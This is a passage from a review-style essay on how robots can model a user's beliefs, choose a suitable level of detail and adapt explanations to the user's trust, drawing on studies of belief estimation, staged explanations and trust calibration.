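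Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated house. A person leaves the house tidy, and their children throw a party and move most of the objects. The person then returns and walks through the rooms with the robot following. The robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was off by about 0.36 metres on average. In a kitchen, an error of that size can place an object in the refrigerator instead of on the worktop beside it. The simulator caused some of the error, because estimates were off by up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved. Perfect object detection and perfect tracking of the person made no real difference.

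A robot that knows which of the user's beliefs are false still has to work out which ones matter. Kolb and colleagues had a small language model choose the objects relevant to what the person wanted to do, such as cooking a meal. When the model considered one object at a time and reasoned about each, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it considered the whole list at once, only 56% of its choices were relevant, but it found 86% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first version because they expect people to mind irrelevant advice more than missing advice.

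The simulated person noticed everything in view, which real people don't. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" with a probability that depends on the viewing angle and on how long the object was visible. Their method also has trouble with the missing can. The robot updates the person's map only with objects they could have seen, so the map doesn't change when the person looks at an empty shelf. The method also relies on a notification whenever an object enters or leaves the home, and the brother is unlikely to send one.

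### Asking and testing

According to Spillner and colleagues, the simplest way to find out what the user expected is to ask. Asking works best when the robot can name two or three beliefs the user might hold. An open question such as "What do you believe about my route?" is much harder to answer, because people don't keep a list of their assumptions.

A robot can learn more about what the user believes by asking the user to predict what it will do. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) use a delivery robot that receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 3 for crossing mud, which the user doesn't know. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for a step. The robot then shows the user a new map and asks which way it will go.

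Here est(M_U) is a particle filter, a large set of candidate beliefs with a weight for each. A demonstration lowers the weight of candidates that conflict with it but doesn't delete them, so the robot can correct its estimate when a test shows that the user didn't learn what the robot had assumed. After a wrong answer, the robot shows the correct route, gives another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding and tests the user again. In a user study, this reduced the regret in people's answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret measures how much worse the predicted routes were than the correct ones, by the robot's own scoring.

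Few people would take a test every time they wanted a drink, so this method suits training a new owner better than a conversation in the kitchen. Much of its value comes from adapting to the individual. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same kind of filter to prepare one fixed course for all its participants, which keeps the experiment consistent but means the course can't be adjusted to correct one person's misconceptions.

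### Remembering what the user already knows

A robot that lives with someone for months can draw on everything they have said and done together. In Spillner and colleagues' main example, a robot has helped bake a birthday cake that has to stay cool until evening. The cake is too big for the refrigerator, so the robot puts it on the patio table. The user asks why the cake is outside.

The robot's decision rests on several facts and rules, and it doesn't know which of them the user lacks. Spillner and colleagues have it rate the support for each one, using its history with this user:

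| Support | For a fact | For a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars | The user told the robot. | The user stated the rule. |
| Two stars | The robot knows that the user saw it. | The user has followed the rule. |
| One star | The user has agreed with it before. | The robot has followed the rule and the user didn't object. |
| None | Nothing suggests that the user knows it. | Nothing suggests that the user accepts it. |

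The robot then gives the item with the least support, which in the example is that it is cool outside. This user knows that the cake won't fit in the refrigerator and had expected to find it in the hallway, which they thought was as cool as the patio. They would have learned nothing new from the robot's most specific rule, which is about the size of the cake.

In the pantry example, the user may have put the cans in the pantry and watched the robot use ice before. The user has no evidence that the refrigerator is empty, so the robot mentions that. It doesn't have to identify the foil first, which helps when the user asks only "Why?"

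Spillner and colleagues haven't evaluated the method, and they list several ways it can fail. Two items may both have no support, the user may disagree with more than one, or the user may have changed their mind about something they once accepted. The single star for a rule is also weak evidence, because a user who didn't object when the robot put leftovers in the cellar may not have known that it did.

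### Letting memories fade

People also forget. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) built a robot memory that allows for this. After each explanation, a language model lists the concepts the user should have learned, such as "The robot cannot reach all objects on the table". The robot stores each concept with the date and a numerical representation of its meaning. A new concept replaces a stored one that means much the same.

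When the user next asks something, the robot retrieves the concepts that are similar enough to the matter in hand. It then estimates the probability that the user still remembers each one, using a forgetting curve that goes back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

P = exp(−λt)

Here t is the time since the explanation and λ sets how fast the memory fades. Gebellí and colleagues say that a designer can adjust λ to the type of user, but they don't report a value, so the values here are invented:

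| | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 per day | exp(−0.35) ≈ 0.70 | exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 |
| λ = 0.01 per day | exp(−0.07) ≈ 0.93 | exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.74 |

After a month, the robot should remind the user about the ice if it uses the faster rate, but could probably leave it out if it uses the slower one. The formula also doesn't account for repetition, which normally makes memories last longer. Replacing a concept only resets its date, so the fifth explanation is treated like the first.

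Gebellí and colleagues simulated users of a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. Each user asked about two topics, then returned after a week or a month to ask about one of those topics or a new one. The robot should shorten its explanation only if the user already knows something relevant. How well it managed this depended on what it used to search its memory. These are the results after a week, with a medium threshold for similarity:

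| Search the memory with | Reduction in length, known topic | Reduction in length, unknown topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 34.8% | 32.4% |
| The robot's records of the event | 45.7% | 26.2% |
| A full draft of the explanation | 39.0% | 2.5% |

The user's question is a poor guide to which of their knowledge is relevant, because "Why didn't you pick the apple?" can have different answers. The apple may have been out of reach, or the robot may not have seen it. It works much better to write a full explanation first and then search for what the user knows about it. After a month, this method shortened explanations by 25.8% on known topics and 4.3% on unknown ones, so the forgetting curve had the intended effect.

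The draft method found only about half of the relevant concepts, but about 95% of those it retrieved were relevant. Missing a relevant concept is safer than retrieving an irrelevant one, since it mostly makes the robot repeat itself rather than leave out something the user needs. However, all the data were synthetic. The results show that the robot shortens the right explanations, but a user study is needed to test whether people understand the shorter ones.

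### Speaking from an uncertain estimate

Often est(M_U) will be a spread of possibilities, and the robot can choose its words to narrow them. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, study a robot that tells a user what it is doing by naming a few steps of its plan. They score a statement o by how well it singles out the robot's plan, π_R, among all the plans π the user considers possible:

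value of o = log P(o | π_R) − log (average of P(o | π) over the possible plans)

The robot estimates both terms with est(M_U). Suppose the user can't tell whether the robot is fetching a drink or crackers. "I'm going to the pantry" fits both plans, so it has no value. "I'll pour it over ice" has value because it fits only the drink plan. A step that isn't in the robot's plan has a value of minus infinity, so the robot will never choose to say it.

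Ten participants watched a simulated robot that had to collect two objects in a warehouse and leave by one of three doors. They guessed its goal as it gradually revealed its plan. When the robot gave the most informative steps first, 85% of their guesses were right after 20% of the plan, or about two steps. To reach the same accuracy, the robot had to reveal half of the plan in reverse order, or almost all of it in normal order. The most informative steps were usually those that achieved part of the goal.

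This is a large effect for such a small study, but it concerns "what" questions. A user who has learned that the robot is getting a drink may still believe there is a cold one in the refrigerator. The method also assumes that the user's model has the same form as the robot's, and the researchers supplied the list of possible goals in the tests. A real robot would have to work out that crackers were a possible goal.

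### Being told is not believing

The memory in Gebellí and colleagues' system treats whatever the robot has explained as something the user has learned. In one study, Soni and colleagues told participants to update their knowledge whenever the robot explained something. Neither approach allows for a user who doubts an explanation, such as one who is told that the brother drank the can but thinks he was at school at the time.

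Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, ask users how confident they are in each claim. The AI starts with a probability P(m) for each possible set of beliefs m. After a claim A in which the user's confidence is p, it updates them:

new P(m) = p × P(m) / P(A) if A is true in m

new P(m) = (1 − p) × P(m) / (1 − P(A)) if A is false in m

Suppose the robot says that the refrigerator is empty and the user rates their confidence in this at 0.3. Then est(M_U) should still assign a probability of 0.7 to the user believing that there is a can in it. A robot that assumed the user believes whatever it says would set this probability to zero, and it could not explain why the user next went to the refrigerator.

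People use such scales differently, so Tang and colleagues also fit a curve for each user that converts stated confidence into a probability. In one example, a rating of 0.6 becomes 0.67. In a test with 184 people who argued with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue suited a company event, the method outperformed earlier methods for such dialogues. Rating every claim would be tiresome in a kitchen, where the robot may learn more by noticing whether the user goes to check a claim.

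### Estimates built on estimates

The robot estimates what the user believes partly from its own model of the world, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) gives an example in a simulated kitchen, where a user puts a plate down on a counter the robot can't see. The robot's model still has the plate in the user's hand, and so does its estimate of what the user believes, although the user knows where they put it.

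The chance of such an error grows with each thing the robot has to estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot has a 90% chance of being right about what is on the shelf and an 80% chance of being right about whether the user noticed. If the two are independent, it has only a 72% chance of being right about both. Given the penalties in the earlier example, it should ask before it explains.

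Bishop and colleagues object to estimating the listener's beliefs in their setting, and call the result an "unverifiable estimate". When a worker writes a handover report, the next worker may still be unknown and nobody can question them, so Bishop and colleagues check their reports against the facts of the task. The objection is strong for a note that the robot leaves for whoever comes home first. It is weaker for a user standing in the kitchen, because the robot can use est(M_U) to predict what that user will ask or do next, then see whether the prediction is right.

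Researchers have rarely tested whether such estimates lead to better explanations. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews studies of robots that reason about people's beliefs. People generally found these robots more helpful and trustworthy, but none of the studies assessed the robots by criteria designed for explanations.

### Several people in the room

If the user, the brother and a guest all see the robot go to the pantry, it may need three versions of est(M_U). One option is to say enough for everyone. Soni and colleagues compared something similar with personalised explanations in their study of 40 people, whom they briefed to play the five types of supervisor. Half heard explanations meant to satisfy any type, and half heard explanations that adapted to them:

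| | Covers every type | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate the robot | 120 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 |

The people who heard more understood less, perhaps because the facts they needed were mixed with facts they already knew. But the study tested each person alone with the robot, not in a group. In the kitchen, the robot could answer the person who asked and let the others ask follow-up questions. It should then update its estimate of what everyone within earshot believes, including the brother, who now knows that the robot saw him.

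### Who can read the profile

A good est(M_U) is also a detailed record of the user, which can include the rooms they entered, what they looked at, what they have forgotten and what they refuse to believe. Spillner and colleagues would add the user's stress, sadness and cognitive abilities, as well as information about guests. To use such a profile, the robot has to recognise who is speaking. Gebellí and colleagues assume that a separate, privacy-aware system does this, but they don't build it.

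The user's privacy also depends on where the robot processes the data. Gebellí and colleagues used OpenAI's models over the internet, so a home robot built the same way would send descriptions of what its user knows to an outside company. Kolb and colleagues chose a language model small enough to run locally, partly for privacy, and Besch and colleagues ran theirs on a workstation next to the robot. Local processing keeps the user's profile from outside companies, but it doesn't prevent the rest of the family from seeing it.

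The robot can also store less. To explain the pantry next month, it needs to know that the user has heard about the ice, but not when the brother was in the kitchen. It can use the forgetting curve to help decide when to delete a concept. With λ = 0.05 per day, the chance that the user still remembers the concept falls below 5% after 60 days, and from then on the robot would explain it again anyway.

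## Setting the level of detail

Once the robot has identified what information its user lacks, it still has to choose how to present it. It can say that the refrigerator has no cans, or that its camera detected no cans on any shelf at 11:58. It can also mention that the shop is too far away, or describe every step up to pouring the drink. People would call any of these additions "more detail", but each changes the explanation in a different way and can affect the user differently.

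### Four things called "detail"

An explanation can use coarse concepts, such as rooms, or fine ones, such as map coordinates. This is its abstraction. It can sum up an errand in one statement or describe each step, which is its specificity. It can give one reason for the robot's choice or several, and it can be long or short. Here is the trip to the pantry at three settings:

| Explanation | Concepts | Steps | Reasons | Words |
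|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fridge has no cans, so I'm going to the pantry." | Everyday | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| "The fridge has no cans and the shop is too far, so I'll take a can from the pantry, get ice from the freezer and pour your drink." | Everyday | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| "My camera matched no can on shelves 1 to 3 at 11:58, so I'm driving 6.2 metres to the pantry." | Sensor results and distances | 1 | 1 | 20 |

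A user who hears the shortest explanation and asks for more detail may be wondering how a warm can will become a cold drink, or whether the robot searched properly. These questions need different details, about the ice and the camera respectively, so a single control marked "detail" wouldn't be enough.

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, built separate controls into a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University that accompanies visitors and carries objects to offices. The robot describes its route according to three settings:

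- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. The four levels use map coordinates; distances, angles and times; left and right turns; or the names of rooms and corridors.
- **Locality** sets which part of the route the robot describes: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one place.
- **Specificity** sets how many statements it makes: one for the whole route, one per floor, or one for each leg.

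To describe its route, the robot labels the route with the chosen vocabulary, selects the part the listener cares about and divides that part into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment. Someone walking with the robot might hear only "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor", while a researcher could hear about every corridor, the bridge and the kitchen.

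Rosenthal and colleagues generated descriptions of 24 routes with all 36 combinations of settings. Leg-by-leg descriptions averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and one-statement descriptions averaged 10 to 18. Coarser vocabulary didn't always save words, because naming rooms and corridors in the shorter descriptions took more words than giving distances and times. The researchers checked that the settings changed the text but didn't test whether anybody understood it better. The descriptions also cover only what the robot did, not why, so no setting would make the robot mention the brother.

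Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, object that this method works only for journeys through buildings. They propose three axes that should suit any task: abstraction, specificity and verbosity. They use "specificity" to mean the range of considerations an explanation covers. A robot that took the longer of two corridors might mention only how crowded they were, or it might add its energy level, its ability to move safely and its objectives. Verbosity is how fully the robot answers. If a user asks about a plan, the robot can describe the last action, all the actions, or all the actions with their preconditions and effects.

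Their simulated robots adjust these settings on request. One robot had delivered a book. When asked for more detail, it added that it had picked the book up by its spine and named the grid cells it had moved to. Another robot had baked biscuits. When asked for a "concise and relevant" description, it replaced "the yellow small ingredient bowl" with "bowl5", which is shorter but doesn't help a person in the kitchen identify the bowl. It handled the next request better, merging all the pouring and stirring into one statement about mixing five ingredients. Each request changed specificity and verbosity together, so a user couldn't ask for another reason without getting a fuller answer in other respects. Sridharan and Meadows had not yet tested the system with users.

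### Computing the least a user needs

A robot often has to choose a level of detail without knowing how much its user understands. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats the user's model, M_U, as a coarser version of the robot's model, M_R, with some facts left out. If Λ is the set of missing facts, each state s in M_R becomes s minus Λ in M_U. Every plan that works in M_R also works in M_U. Some plans that fail in M_R also seem to work in M_U, because M_U omits the facts that make them fail.

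The possible user models form a lattice, a network with M_R at the bottom. Each step up removes one fact, and the model at the top is that of a user who knows none of the facts in question. With four such facts, there are up to 2⁴ = 16 possible user models.

In the main example, a rover on Mars is going to sample a rock, but it first drives to its lander to recharge. The operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The operator may be unaware of any of four facts: whether the battery is above 25%, above 50% or above 75%, and whether the sample store is full. The rover finds its explanation in three steps:

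1. **Use the foil to rule out models.** An operator who knew that sampling needs the battery above 75%, and that it was lower, wouldn't have suggested driving straight to the rock. The rover discards every model in which the operator's suggestion fails. In the researchers' lattice, six models remain.
2. **Keep only the coarsest models.** Learning more true facts can reveal new obstacles to the operator's suggestion but can't remove one. An explanation that works for the least informed operator therefore works for a better informed one too. This leaves two models to check.
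3. **Find the cheapest explanation that works for both.** "Rock sampling needs the battery above 75 percent" is enough.

The rover can leave out the lower thresholds and the sample store without ever identifying which of the six models the operator has.

The size of an explanation is the number of changes it makes to the user's model, and one fact can require several changes. For example, the 75% threshold also applies to soil sampling, so the rover's full explanation mentions soil even though the operator asked only about a rock. A designer could shorten the explanation by covering only the actions the operator suggested.

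With several foils, the robot has to find the cheapest set of facts that rules them all out. Suppose the user asks why the robot didn't go to the shop or to the spare refrigerator in the garage. The shop is closed and the garage is locked, but the robot's battery is also too low for either trip. One fact about the battery then replaces two others. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, by showing that it is as hard as a well-known problem called set cover. No known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind quickly. A robot can settle for a good answer by repeatedly choosing the fact p with the lowest value of

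C_p / (number of remaining foils that p rules out)

where C_p is the cost of explaining p. The total cost stays within a logarithmic factor of the cheapest.

The researchers tried this on 30 problems in each of five standard planning domains, randomly choosing half of the types of fact as those the user might not know. In the rover problems with one foil, the smallest explanation made 3.6 changes on average, compared with 169 for explaining everything. With four foils, the quick method took 49 seconds instead of 204, but made 11.4 changes instead of 10.9. The reduction was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where four foils needed about 136 changes out of 221. Those explanations involved only two or three types of fact, so counting the types would have badly underestimated how much the user had to take in.

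The method assumes that the user is ignorant but not mistaken. It covers someone who has never thought about whether the refrigerator is stocked, but not someone who wrongly believes that it holds a can. The researchers leave mistaken users for later work. The method also explains only why a foil would fail, so it can't explain why the robot rejected a shop that is open but farther away, because going there would work.

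A robot may be able to judge a user's level more simply, from how detailed their question is. In one demonstration, a Fetch robot putting away groceries can't find a way to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf, so it asks a person for help. A novice asks why it doesn't finish the job itself, and learns that it can't reach the shelf. An expert suggests a particular grip on the jar, and learns that this grip would make the robot collide with the table. Each question is about as detailed as the answer it needs, so it gives the robot a good first estimate of the user's level.

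*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) develops the approach further. User studies of some abstraction-based methods have tested whether people found the explanations satisfactory but haven't compared the methods directly, so they give little guidance on which to choose. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, also by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, proposes using a simplified model to explain the robot's actions to users who know all the relevant facts but can't reason as far as the robot.

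### Accurate, full or simple

The lattice gives the least detail a user needs in principle, but people may do better with more. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* using two measures. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. Completeness has a different meaning in model reconciliation, where an explanation is complete as soon as the robot's plan looks best to the user.

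Seventeen people listened to up to eight songs from a music recommender that chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes, and songs by combining 100 decision trees. Paper sheets explained its choices. The soundest sheets showed some of the actual trees, while the least sound showed a substitute that used a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete sheets covered all 15 listeners and gave an overview of the process, while the least complete covered five listeners and had no overview. After each song, a researcher asked why the system had recommended it. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on how many more correct statements than incorrect ones the person made.

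| Explanation | Understanding | Trust and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Three of the four best scores | Most people rated it highly for accuracy and coverage |
| Sound but incomplete | Among the worst | More trust than the simplified version, but little benefit for the effort |
| Simplified but complete | Second-best average | Best benefit for the effort, but the three lowest trust ratings |
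| Medium on both | Mostly near the bottom | Little benefit for the effort |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest version to overwhelm people. One person with the simplified version couldn't understand why the system kept returning to loudness and ignoring energy. The ranking is tentative because each group had only four or five people and there were no significance tests.

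Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, applied the same two measures to underwater vehicles. They showed mission videos to 21 people who worked on software for such vehicles. In the videos, an operator asks the system questions such as why a vehicle is spiralling up. A terse answer is that it is getting a GPS fix. A detailed one adds that it is doing so at the start of a survey to improve the data. Seven people saw each version and rated their own understanding from 1 to 7:

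| Explanation | What the vehicle was doing | How such vehicles work | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several terse reasons | 6.14 | 5.57 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.57 | 5.05 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.19 | 4.81 | 68% |

Explanations that gave several terse reasons scored significantly higher than the other versions on both measures of understanding, but the differences in trust weren't significant. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's ratings of three videos as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Participants judged their own understanding, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict the vehicle's actions better.

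The researchers simplified explanations in different ways in the two experiments, which may be why the results seem to conflict about whether simplifying helps. The loudness explanation described a process that the recommender didn't use. "It's getting a GPS fix" is true but leaves out the purpose, which an expert can probably work out. A robot can therefore say "the fridge has no cans" without mentioning shelves, but shouldn't invent a simpler rule such as "I always get drinks from the pantry".

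The "several reasons" in the underwater study were also competing guesses about a vehicle in poor contact with its operator. In one video, the system first gave a single likely reason, then a different one once it had more data. People who saw this version were more confused than those who saw all the possibilities from the start. A kitchen robot that has a record of why it went to the pantry doesn't need to list competing reasons. But if its only information is that its camera found no can, "someone may have taken it, or it may be behind the milk" is a better explanation than a confident guess about the brother.

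### Detail under time pressure

Designers might expect a hurried user to want fewer words. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, tested this at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev with 60 students, who steered a robot around obstacles in a simulated clinic. Half had 70 seconds for each obstacle, and half had no time limit. Every student received three kinds of guidance, one at each obstacle:

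- **High:** one movement at a time, such as "Turn left 90 degrees", with the next instruction only after the student had finished.
- **Medium:** a turn and a movement together, such as "Turn left and move forward", again one instruction at a time.
- **Low:** all the turns in one sentence before the student started.

The low level gave the worst results on every measure, with or without a time limit. Students took longer, hit more obstacles, made more wrong movements and asked for more help. Without a time limit, the high level led to fewer collisions, wrong movements and requests for help than the medium level. With a limit, the high and medium levels did not differ significantly on any measure, although the researchers had predicted that hurried students would do best with the medium level.

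The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of brevity, because the low level was both the shortest and the only one that came all at once, and no student received the full instructions in advance. The "explanations" were also directions for driving the robot and gave no reasons for its decisions. The results are good evidence that people work better when they get instructions as they need them, but weak evidence about how long an answer to "why?" should be.

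### Giving an explanation in stages

A robot can also make its reasons easier to take in by giving each one when it becomes relevant. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a voice assistant whose user, Mark, has no coffee beans, an early meeting and a broken car. The assistant mentions the beans when he wants coffee and the car when he needs a taxi, instead of listing everything when he wakes.

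Their method compares the robot's plan with the plan the user expects and finds the first step where they differ. The robot then looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the two plans agree through that step. It tells the user those facts just before the step, updates its estimate of the user's model and looks for the next difference. In the kitchen, it could mention the empty refrigerator as it sets off and the warm cans as it turns towards the freezer.

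A later fact can make an earlier step look wrong again, so one version of the method chooses facts that keep all the earlier steps looking sensible. A second version checks only the next action, assuming that a busy user won't reconsider earlier ones. A third allows for the fact that several plans may seem equally good to the user, and explains only when the robot's steps fit none of them.

Zakershahrak and colleagues tested the three versions with people recruited online, who supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. The participants didn't know some of the rover's limits, such as its small storage space. They had to say which of its 30 actions were questionable, and the researchers had planted two random actions for them to find:

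| How people received the explanation | Correct judgements | Actions called questionable |
|---|---|---|
| In stages, by one of the three versions | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |
| All at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| In parts, spread out at random | 75% | 8.8 |

People also reported a lower workload with the staged explanations. The benefit comes from giving each fact when it is relevant, because splitting the explanation at random did worse than giving it all at once. The benefit doesn't come just from saying less, since one staged version gave six facts and the all-at-once explanation gave five.

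The researchers recruited 150 people but analysed only the 94 who had found both planted actions. Each group lost a similar number, so the exclusions probably don't explain the differences between groups, but the results describe people who were already doing fairly well. *Understandable Robots* (Kumar, 2021) cites later work by Zakershahrak and colleagues in which progressive explanations improved performance in a scavenger hunt and an escape-room task.

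Explaining the robot's actions in stages suits a user who stays to watch. A user who is about to leave the kitchen, or who has to approve the plan before the robot starts, needs the important facts first.

### When a short answer isn't enough

A short explanation can be true and answer the question but still lead the user to make a mistake. After hearing about the 75% threshold, the Mars operator may charge the battery for the next day's sampling and forget that the store is full. People are also poor judges of what an explanation leaves out. Everyone in the music experiment had a full list of the features the recommender used, but at some point they all assumed it also used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. The rover could prevent some of these mistakes by saying that the battery is "one of the things" it checks before sampling.

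Chen, Li and colleagues offer a way to think about what to include. They model an explainer as someone who changes the listener's mental model in whatever way will help the listener most in future, and report that this matches how people explain plans in a wide variety of situations. A simple rule in the same spirit is to add a fact if

p × h > c

where p is the probability that the user would otherwise make a mistake, h is the harm it would do, and c is the effort of listening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the user will wrongly blame the brother unless they know that the camera can't see behind the milk. If the harm is 10 and the effort is 1, the robot should mention the camera, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the fact is which pantry shelf holds the cans, p is close to zero and the robot can leave it out. Trust affects this choice as well, because a user who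 doubts the robot may need evidence that another user would find tedious.

Researchers disagree about how much a known foil lets the robot leave out. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that complete explanations are too great a burden. Winikoff found that the typical contrastive explanation stayed the same length even when the full explanations grew longer. People who received contrastive explanations also reported more trust and better understanding. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) gives two reasons to expect such benefits: contrastive explanations are easier to take in, and they address what the person doesn't know.

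However, a user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that complete descriptions of a policy were generally more effective than contrastive ones when the complete descriptions were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. A contrastive description gives only the differences from another policy, so the reader has to keep that other policy in mind, which may explain why the findings differ. A user who asks "Why not the fridge?" already has that alternative in mind, but a user who has to remember an entire policy may find the complete description easier to read.

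Designers can avoid some of these choices by offering a short answer first and more detail on request. Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people move from a concrete explanation of one decision to a general overview of the system. In their experiment, people relied mostly on the explanations of particular songs and artists. They seldom used the overview, but half of those who did later described the process correctly. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents a household robot that uses a language model to narrate its actions at different levels of abstraction, for users from complete novices to robotics experts.

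Layered explanations work only if users know there is more to ask about. Stange and Kopp's participants hesitated to request explanations, so the opening sentence should include anything the user needs to avoid a harmful mistake. The robot can also add detail without waiting for a request. Kumar proposes that a robot treat a user's mistake as a sign that its last explanation was not detailed enough, and make the next one more detailed. For example, if the user opens the refrigerator after hearing that the robot is "getting the drink from the pantry", the robot could add that there are no cans in the refrigerator.

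The level of detail users prefer may not be the one that helps them most. Winikoff's participants preferred contrastive explanations only in some scenarios, although there was stronger evidence that these explanations were beneficial. In the clinic experiment, preferences mostly agreed with performance. Without a time limit, 53% of the students preferred the most detailed guidance, which also led to the fewest errors. But two of the 30 students with a time limit preferred the single sentence, because they trusted their own judgement more than the robot's instructions. The single sentence gave the worst results for the group, though Kumar and colleagues don't report whether it did for those two students.

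## Allowing for trust and testing what the user understood

Sakai and Nagai say the right level of detail depends on the user's trust as well as their knowledge, but their formula for an explanation ε, plan(est(M_U) + ε) = plan(M_R), has no term for trust. It applies only if the user believes ε.

Bayes' rule shows how much that depends on trust. Let q be how probable the user thinks it is that there is a can in the refrigerator. Let r be how often they think the robot is right when it reports whether a can is there. If the robot reports no can, the user should think

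P(can | report) = q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r)

With an invented q of 0.9, this gives:

| How often the user thinks the robot is right (r) | Probability of a can, after the robot reports none |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

The user will conclude that the can is probably gone only if they trust the robot's report more than their own memory (r > q).

But r is only the user's opinion. If the camera is right 70% of the time, a user whose r is 0.99 will give reports much more weight than they deserve. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is at the task in hand. Sakai and Nagai's definition doesn't distinguish calibrated trust from overtrust, because an explanation satisfies it whenever the plans match, even if the user should have doubted the robot.

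### What to tell a trusting user and a doubtful one

A user who trusts the robot may need fewer reasons, but is also the least likely to look behind the milk. Trust therefore raises p, the probability that the user will make a mistake without a given fact, and can justify an extra sentence under the rule of adding a fact when p × h > c. So the robot should give this user a clearer warning about what the camera can't see.

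A doubtful user may want more reasons, but hearing them from the same robot won't necessarily help. If the robot adds that it checked three shelves at 11:58, the user has to take its word for that too. A better explanation gives the user something they can check themselves, for example by opening the refrigerator door on the way past.

The robot therefore has to consider the user's trust together with its own reliability:

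| | The robot is reliable here | The robot is unreliable here |
|---|---|---|
| **The user trusts it** | "Your brother drank the cold can." | "I found no can, but I can't see behind the milk." |
| **The user doubts it** | "Your brother drank the cold can. The empty one is in the bin." | "I'm not sure there's no can. Could you look behind the milk?" |

### Adapting explanations to measured trust

*Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that adapts its explanations to the user's trust. Sixty people each had eight minutes to rescue victims in a simulated disaster area with the help of an artificial teammate, RescueBot. Whenever RescueBot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do. It could support this by stating its confidence, naming the features that mattered most, or describing what would have changed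 its advice.

Four versions of RescueBot decided how much of this reasoning to give:

- One varied the amount at random.
- One estimated the participant's trust from how many suggestions they had followed or rejected, and gave more reasoning when trust fell.
- One gave more reasoning when the participant's predicted performance fell.
- One gave more reasoning when the participant's estimated workload fell.

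People whose explanations adapted to their trust reported significantly more trust than those in the random group, but so did people whose explanations adapted to their workload. It is therefore doubtful that estimating trust made the difference. The random group is also a weak baseline, because an agent that explains a lot at one moment and little at the next may be irritating. No group received a constant amount of explanation.

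Participants whose explanations adapted to their performance were more satisfied with the explanations than the random group (4.23 against 3.74 on average) but scored fewer points (19.2 against 25.0). Verhagen and colleagues think they scored lower because the people doing worst had the most to read. With 15 people in each group and at least nine comparisons, no result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

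The experiment also didn't measure whether people trusted RescueBot when its advice was good and doubted it when it was bad. *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust* (Vogel, 2022) points out that people may make poor use of an agent if their trust doesn't match its trustworthiness. RescueBot's rule could make this mismatch worse, because someone who followed every suggestion, including the bad ones, would get the least reasoning, while someone who rejected only the bad ones would look distrustful and get more.

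A kitchen robot could do better by waiting to find out whether it was right before updating its estimate of the user's trust. If the user checks the refrigerator and finds a can behind the milk, the robot should record that the user was right to doubt it and leave that estimate unchanged.

### Explanations that raise trust

Most experiments test whether explanations increase trust. Edmonds and colleagues (2019) compared different ways for a robot to learn a task and to explain its actions to an observer. They wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that the explanations people trusted most did not correspond to the learning methods that performed best, and concluded that designers need to work on performance and explanation separately. The mismatch also puts faithfulness at risk, because a designer who picks explanations by how much people trust them may describe a part of the system that contributes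 little to its success.

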